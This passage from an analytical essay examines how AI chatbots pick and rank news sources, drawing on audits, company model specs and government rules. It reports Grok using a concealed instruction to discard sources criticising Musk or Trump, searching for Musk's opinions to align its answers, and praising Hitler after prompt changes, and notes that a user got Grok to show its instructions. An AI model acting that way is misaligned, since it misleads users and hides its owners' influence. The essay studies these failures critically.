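Each chatbot gave about 24 answers, so most of the gaps between neighbouring chatbots in the table come to three answers or fewer and could easily be due to chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks had also published much more during the period, so the chatbots may have had no preference between the two.

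A month later, NPR found the same problem with other sites. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, describes asking ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan congressional race cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote a single Democrat, and NPR couldn't find out who runs them. ChatGPT cited at least one of the ten in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Huo notes that Google's products avoided promoting the sites.

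NewsGuard's results differ from those of the propaganda experiment partly because the researchers measured different things. In August, NPR judged whether the chatbots' answers in the propaganda experiment were right. NewsGuard's analysts counted citations of partisan sites, which even an accurate answer can include. The chatbots in NPR's experiment also cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites, about as often as the search engines linked to them, so they would have looked worse if NPR had counted citations.

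The deception was also different. The monastery story was false, and other pages contradicted it. The Kalamazoo Beacon misleads readers about who is writing and leaves out McCann's opponents, but every sentence on the site could be true, and McCann may really have published the most detailed plan. An assistant that checks claims one at a time might therefore find nothing wrong.

A model that weighs evidence can handle this in principle, but only if it examines the source. A site that exists to promote McCann will praise his plan whether or not it is the best one, so its praise has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly count. Looking through the Beacon's 16 stories would have been enough to reveal that purpose.

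In August, seven weeks before NewsGuard's audit came out, a local Alaska news outlet called the Juneau Independent reported who was behind two of the sites in the audit. American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, was behind The Alaska Navigator. A chatbot that had searched for the publishers' names before citing the sites could have told its users who they were.

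NewsGuard sells ratings that would warn people about sites like these. Its analysts also built the prompts around known partisan sites, so 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general. NPR's later test makes it unlikely that the problem arises only from NewsGuard's choice of prompts, although NPR also looked at races it knew such sites were targeting.

### Errors in answers with good sources

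Better sources would not fix every bad answer. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a study of how AI assistants handle news. They found significant issues in 45% of the answers and sourcing problems in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). So at least 14% of the answers had a significant issue but no sourcing problem.

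The models have changed a lot since that study, but people still quoted its figures in July 2026, when the EBU called for AI rules that treat public broadcasters as "anchors of trust". Broadcasters, like NewsGuard, have an interest in showing that AI handles news badly.

In a newer study, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study counted 90% of the election answers as failures, but an answer could fail on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so many of them may have had no factual error.

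The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports Forum AI's finding that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. This may be because those answers are longer and have more chances to contain an error, so they could be just as accurate per statement as short ones. Even so, a reader who takes respectable links as proof that everything in an answer is right will often be wrong.

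Some errors appear after the assistant has chosen its sources. NPR describes research at Washington University in St. Louis that found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. No ranking can prevent these errors, but a designer can have software compare each sentence with the page it cites, which doesn't require anyone to decide which sources deserve trust.

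### Where a ranking still helps, and where it gets in the way

Weighing evidence well helps little when there is hardly any evidence. The Star notes that chatbots often struggle with breaking stories, when little information is available online. An assistant asked about the stand collapse at least has a reasonable starting point if it has information on how often first counts from city governments, newspapers and eyewitnesses have turned out to be right.

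A ranking also helps protect models from text written to influence them. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that a Moscow-based network called Pravda spreads falsehoods across the web to influence chatbots rather than to persuade readers directly. Such a network can cheaply publish many pages that closely match a likely question and repeat the same claim. Close matches swayed the models that Wan and colleagues tested, and repetition swayed those in *Whose Facts Win?*, but neither tactic improves a site's record.

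A list of trusted sources works better against new sites than a list of bad sources does. The Alaska Independent registered its web address on 30 May 2026, and the Juneau Independent exposed its backers on 7 August. A list of bad sources could easily have missed the site for the ten weeks in between, while a list of trusted sources would have excluded it from the start. But a list of established national outlets would also have excluded the Juneau Independent and its report on the site's backers.

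Ranking sources by authority can exclude the best evidence when it comes from an obscure source. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunking and summarised it for him. A system that searched only leading English-language outlets would have missed it.

A ranking can make a deception more effective if the assistant misidentifies the source. One question in the propaganda experiment was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI did say, in the sixth paragraph of its answer, that it could find no official confirmation. An assistant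 that ranked established magazines highly would have had more reason to believe the forgery and less reason to include that warning. It needs to check that the claim appears on the magazine's own website before it applies any ranking.

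## What companies and governments have done with the power to rank

Several AI companies publish some of what they tell their models about sources. Their documents differ mainly in how far evidence may outweigh official standing.

### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic goes furthest. In January 2026 it published a constitution, a long description of how its Claude models should think and behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to hold beliefs as confidently as the evidence warrants, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". The constitution also covers material that Claude comes across while working, such as search results. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, but should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites.

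Together, these passages amount to the moderate form of evidence weighting. When the WHO denied in March 2020 that Covid-19 was airborne, a model following the constitution could still have called airborne spread possible. But neither passage specifies who decides which websites are low-quality. In practice, Claude decides, using whatever source preferences it learned in training.

OpenAI gives standing a little more weight. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, the company asks for "evidence-based information from reliable sources" on factual questions. Where views differ, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance usually matches the evidence, but not in the hardest cases. In February 2020, most experts accepted that the new coronavirus had a natural origin, although nobody had found much direct evidence.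 The passage gives no rule for dividing attention in such a case and does not define a reliable source.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how easily a designer can misread a conflict between sources. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer, dated January 2025, is about 6,972,807, from Worldometer, a website that uses United Nations data. OpenAI marks the answer 6,109,644, from Paraguay's 2022 census, as a violation because it is probably out of date. OpenAI's point is that the model should look figures up instead of relying on memory. But the approved figure is 14% higher, and populations don't normally grow that much in a little over two years. The census and the UN-based estimate disagree, so a good answer would have mentioned both.

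OpenAI revised the spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that the model should not guess that a user wants a particular slant. This restriction matters more now because the new version also covers how the model should use past chats and memories. Without that limit, an assistant could infer from old conversations that someone dislikes a newspaper and stop using that newspaper without telling them.

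Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the revision with the previous version and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. An earlier update, in August, may matter more for disputed facts. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarified how the model should handle questions with false or unsupported premises, such as why Ukraine bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the spec, so the document is better evidence of what the company wants than of what ChatGPT does.

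xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has changed its instructions for the chatbot Grok several times. In May 2025 it warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to Fortune (2025). On its own, that is close to the strong form of evidence weighting. In July it added a line telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The same instruction asked Grok to find sources representing all parties, and told it that it need not repeat the assumption to the user.

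Looking for sources on all sides fits evidence weighting. The assumption about the media is closer to a fixed ranking, because it discounts one kind of source before anyone has looked at the claim. It covers only opinions, so the newspaper's count of 31 people injured in the stand collapse should be unaffected, while an editorial blaming the city would count for less. The assumption doesn't apply to equally opinionated officials or X users.

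Even where the assumption is right, it is a reason for Grok to ignore the editorial but not to think the city was blameless.

### Grok, Musk and the media

In February 2025 an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok 3's instructions. VentureBeat reported that the instructions included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out.

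This selected sources by their conclusion, so it was neither a fixed ranking nor evidence weighting. A list that puts newspapers above private individuals will sometimes favour Musk and sometimes embarrass him. But if Grok discards every page containing the accusation that Musk has spread misinformation, the remaining pages won't contain it whether or not it is true, so its absence is not evidence either way.

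Outsiders found the line because Grok would display its instructions. Babuschkin said xAI left them unprotected on purpose, so that users could see what the company was asking of the model. Under OpenAI's 2025 spec, by contrast, a model should refuse to reveal instructions marked as confidential, and the company promises to be open when it significantly changes ChatGPT's behaviour through such instructions. Users have to trust OpenAI to keep that promise because, unlike Grok's users, they can't read the instructions themselves. The promise is among the spec's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz found unchanged in 2026.

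A subtler version of the same policy would have changed a source's authority score, leaving no evidence to photograph. In the made-up scores for the stand collapse, the newspaper took the second of two places in the model's input, ahead of the spectator's post. Suppose someone at the company lowered the newspaper's authority score from 0.7 to 0.3. Its total would fall from 0.99 to 0.91, just below the spectator's 0.92, and the figure of 31 would never reach the model. The model's instructions would look the same, and the model could not disclose the change because nothing in its input would show it.

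In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, and The Decoder reports that one staff member had made it alone. The company then started publishing Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Verge's article *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. If Grok had raised the subject only when users asked about South Africa, far fewer people would have suspected that someone had altered it.

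Because xAI published Grok's instructions, the public could easily track the July changes. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that the line about media bias appeared at 7:01 pm Eastern time on a Sunday, but notes that xAI could also have made changes it did not publish. Two days later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI temporarily withdrew an instruction that had encouraged politically incorrect claims.

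On 11 July xAI instructed Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* analysis, reports that Grok's answers then moved further to the right. On 8 July Grok had answered that the number of genders was potentially infinite. By 11 July it answered that there were two and called the earlier idea "subjective fluff", though no new evidence about gender had appeared in those three days. The instruction is reasonable advice, since a careful reader would prefer a transcript to a news report about it, but a model can interpret advice about method as a hint about which conclusions its designer wants.

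The same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched X for Musk's posts. Its published instructions did not tell it to do that. In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI said that when asked what it thought, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the instructions so that Grok would give its own analysis, and posted the new text on GitHub.

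This source preference was visible only because Grok displayed its searches. A model that had absorbed Musk's views in training could give the same answer without searching, leaving no trace of where it came from. Reading the instructions would not have revealed the cause in either case, because nobody had written an instruction to prefer Musk's views.

### Grokipedia

A company can also create the source that assistants cite. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its language model writes, as an alternative to Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares the text and citations of 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole site at the time, with Wikipedia's. It also cites Taha Yasseri's review of 1,800 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and their Grokipedia counterparts. Yasseri found that Grokipedia copied much from Wikipedia but "privileges fluency and narrative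 over attribution".

DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes a finding by Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator that nearly 22% of the Grokipedia articles examined relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2% on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own editors drew up that blacklist, so Wikipedia was bound to do better on this measure. DiResta's personal experience is more direct evidence of harm. Grokipedia's original entry on DiResta, who studies online manipulation, falsely claimed that a Stanford team that included DiResta had censored 22 million tweets. Grokipedia had taken the claim from a hostile commentator.

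Other companies' assistants now cite Grokipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gives figures that Ahrefs published in March:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in AI answers | 24.9 million | 356,200 | 70 to 1 |
| AI citations per page | 6.69 | 0.48 | 14 to 1 |
| Monthly visits from search | about 2.1 billion | about 1.3 million | about 1,600 to 1 |

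Wikipedia is far ahead of Grokipedia on every absolute measure. But for each visitor who arrives through search, Grokipedia gets about 23 times as many AI citations as Wikipedia. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode cite Grokipedia most.

OpenAI's and Google's AI systems could have come to use Grokipedia, Musk's encyclopedia, without anyone at either company deciding to trust it. Ahrefs compared 10,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on the same topics and found them very similar in meaning, with an average score of 0.791. Search software that scores passages by meaning will therefore often rate both versions as highly relevant. An assistant that finds the same statement in both encyclopedias may also count them as two sources when Grokipedia has copied Wikipedia.

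*The Guardian* found in January 2026 that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in answers on obscure subjects, such as the finances of Iranian institutions, but not when asked about some well-known falsehoods that Grokipedia had repeated. Obscure subjects have fewer competing pages and fewer readers who would spot an error.

Links to Grokipedia are much easier to see than how the site is maintained. DiResta and Robertson (2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*) discovered in August that it had stopped processing suggested corrections. PPC Land reports that 13,002 suggestions were left unprocessed. Users had asked Grokipedia to add the undisputed fact that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public in June, but the page still did not mention it. Two automated accounts had made 57.8% of all edit requests before they too stopped.

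The site began updating again in September. Монахова reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that Grok had checked the pages on Barack Obama and Musk. Until then, assistants that cited Grokipedia received no notice that its entries had not changed since April. The researchers noticed because they had submitted corrections and could track them. If Grokipedia had kept accepting harmless corrections and ignored only those that embarrassed its owner, the backlog would not have revealed this.

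### Licensing deals and blocked crawlers

Commercial decisions can change a ranking even when nobody involved is thinking about truth. OpenAI has paid to use articles from AP, Axel Springer, the *Financial Times*, News Corp, *The Guardian* and others. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023 and later licensed its work to Amazon. A company has a commercial reason to use pages it has paid for and a legal reason to avoid those of a publisher that is suing it.

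Some deals may have included better placement. In May 2024 the trade magazine *Adweek* reported on leaked slides in which OpenAI offered publishers "priority placement" in ChatGPT's answers. If a company sells placement, a source can rise in the ranking without becoming more reliable. OpenAI stated in March 2026 that it does not intend its models to optimise answers for revenue. That commitment covers only the model's aims, so it would not prevent a contract from determining which pages the model receives.

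Publishers can also remove themselves by listing the crawlers they do not want in a file called robots.txt, which the better-known AI companies say they respect. The Reuters Institute found that by the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news websites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers. The share was 79% in the United States and 20% in Mexico and Poland, so blocking also changes which countries' journalism an assistant can read.

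The BBC announced in 2023 that it had blocked OpenAI's crawler, while *The Guardian* signed a licensing deal with the company in 2025. These decisions probably largely explain why one study found that ChatGPT often cited *The Guardian* and never cited the BBC. Blocking could also explain why the BBC appears often in Google's AI Overviews but not in Gemini. Google lets a publisher keep its pages out of Gemini and remain in Search, but it treats AI Overviews as part of Search.

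Reputable sources are more likely than unreliable ones to block crawlers, because they have more to sell. *Is Misinformation More Open?*, a 2025 study, found that 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If there were 100 sites of each kind, and every site that blocks any crawler blocked the same one, that crawler could read 40 reputable sites and 91 misinformation sites. The reputable share of the pool would fall from 50% to 31%. The real effect on any one assistant is smaller, since sites block different crawlers and some assistants have licences. Still, a designer who leaves the choice of sources to the market is unlikely to get a neutral selection.

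A reader can hardly detect any of this. An answer contains no sign that a better article exists on a site the assistant cannot open. Outsiders can compare public robots.txt files, but they usually cannot see the prices and placement terms in licensing contracts.

### United States

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking means giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not promote.

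The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued the detailed rules in December 2025. It told agencies to put these requirements into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A supplier can comply partly by disclosing documents such as its model's instructions, specifications or test results, and it does not have to hand over the model's weights. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke the rules, the supplier may have to pay for removing the model.

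The order defines truth-seeking as something close to weighing evidence, and it contains no list of approved sources. A company could satisfy much of the definition by describing real disagreements honestly. But an agency that answers to the president judges whether a model complies, so a company that fears for its contracts might soften answers that contradict the administration even if no one tells it to. The order does not apply to the models the public uses, but training a separate model for the government costs money, so changes made for the government can spread to the public's models too.

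The government has also put pressure on outside raters. Advertising agencies use NewsGuard's scores to keep their clients' adverts off unreliable websites, and some conservative outlets complain that this costs them money. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded documents from NewsGuard for an investigation into advertising boycotts. The FTC later approved a merger between two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on condition that the merged firm not steer adverts according to publishers' political views. NewsGuard argues that the FTC worded the condition to stop the merged firm from using NewsGuard's ratings.

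NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for opinions that the First Amendment protects. The dispute is about advertising, but it also affects AI assistants, because a company choosing a rater for one now has to consider the risk of an investigation as well as the accuracy of the ratings. The FTC's concern has some basis, since ad agencies that all used one list could cut off an outlet's income together. But a regulator that makes one rater's product harder to sell also influences the ranking, even if it never publishes its own.

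In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, about what he called ideological bias. He complained that in Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, editors rated CNN and MSNBC as generally reliable but Fox News as unreliable on politics and science. Two months earlier, leaders of the House Oversight Committee had asked the foundation for records about attempts to manipulate articles, including information that could identify some editors.

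These letters cannot change an entry on the list, which volunteers control. But editors who think Congress could learn their names may stay out of the next debate about Fox News. ChatGPT cites Wikipedia more than any other site in the United States, so this would also affect assistants' answers. The complaint still deserves an answer on its merits, which can be found in the discussions behind each rating that Wikipedia already publishes.

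### China

China's government sets a fixed ranking by law. Under rules from 2017, a website or app that republishes news may take it only from state-approved organisations. The internet regulator's 2021 list named 1,358 of them and dropped *Caixin*, a magazine known for its investigations. The regulator wrote these rules for news websites and apps, not chatbots, but they determine much of what a Chinese assistant can find on the open web.

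Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard calls for developers to sample each source of training text and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. A designer could use the same procedure to reject sources with many factual errors, but the standard's list of harmful material includes content that undermines state power or national unity. An accurate history of the Tiananmen Square massacre could therefore count against its publisher.

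The approved list is public, as a fixed ranking should be, so anyone can see that *Caixin* is missing. The training filter is much less visible. A user whose assistant says little about a protest cannot tell whether it is refusing to answer or its training data contained nothing about the event.

### European Union and United Kingdom

European rules mostly try to make powerful companies treat publishers fairly. But EU law lets member states require television services to give "appropriate prominence" to programmes of general interest, and Britain's Media Act of 2024 secures a visible place for public broadcasters on connected televisions. Neither law requires a chatbot to prefer a public broadcaster's account of an event. In July 2026, public broadcasters were still asking the EU for AI rules that favour them.

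The European Media Freedom Act, most of which took effect in August 2025, protects publishers that declare themselves editorially independent and subject to regulation. Before a very large platform removes or restricts such a publisher's content for breaking the platform's terms, it must normally give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply. The law gives some weight to a publisher's standing, but it doesn't guarantee the publisher a particular ranking.

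Under the Digital Markets Act, Google must rank search results on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers that carry commercial partners' content. Google says its policy fights spam. The same demotion could both improve the quality of results and serve a company's business, so it can be hard to tell which purpose a ranking serves.

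The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gained similar powers over Google Search in October 2025, and they extend to AI Overviews and AI Mode. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to show that its ranking is fair and to give publishers a way to complain. It also proposed letting publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews without leaving Search. This would give publishers more bargaining power, but if many of the best publishers opted out, AI Overviews would have to rely on worse sources.

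All these rules protect publishers. A newspaper can complain if Google demotes it unfairly, but a reader who gets the city's figure of 14 injured when the true figure is 31 has no similar right.

### Published instructions, change logs, audits and user control

The Verge reported in May 2025 that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that had published their chatbots' standing instructions. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes intended behaviour in more detail but is not the text that ChatGPT receives with each question. Either kind of document would reveal a rule like the one that protected Musk from criticism in February 2025, but not the search index, the weight given to authority or the effects of training, where a company could most easily hide a preference.

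The same documents have change logs. GitHub keeps earlier versions of Grok's published instructions, so outsiders can date a change to the minute. OpenAI also posts the spec there, along with the questions it uses to test whether models follow it. A log is less useful when a company changes a lot at once. Mowshowitz needed a specially made comparison to read the October 2026 revision because OpenAI had moved or reworded so much of the text. I know of no major company that publishes a log of changes to how its software ranks sources. When Reddit nearly vanished from ChatGPT's citations in August 2026, a tracking firm had to infer that something had changed.

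Outside audits catch large changes much more easily than small ones. Suppose an assistant cites a newspaper in 10% of its answers. If the company removes the newspaper entirely, an outsider who asks 100 questions before the change and 100 after it will very probably notice. If the company only reduces the share to 8%, the outsider needs about 3,200 questions each time to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the change from random variation. Journalists can ask a few hundred questions, as NPR and NewsGuard's analysts did, but detecting subtle changes requires automated access or the company's cooperation.

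The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the company obeys the act, including its requirement to explain the main factors in its recommendations. They do not check whether the sources it favours are right. Checking that would require access to the ranking software and a set of once-disputed claims that later evidence has settled.

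Users have only limited control over ranking. Google lets readers mark preferred sites, and anyone can ask an assistant to use only hospital records. Under OpenAI's spec, a user can explicitly replace the default of objectivity with a chosen point of view. But users can't select a page that the index doesn't contain, and they may not know that there is anything to correct. In one example from the 2025 spec, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this. OpenAI generally allows it, and trusts that developers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors.
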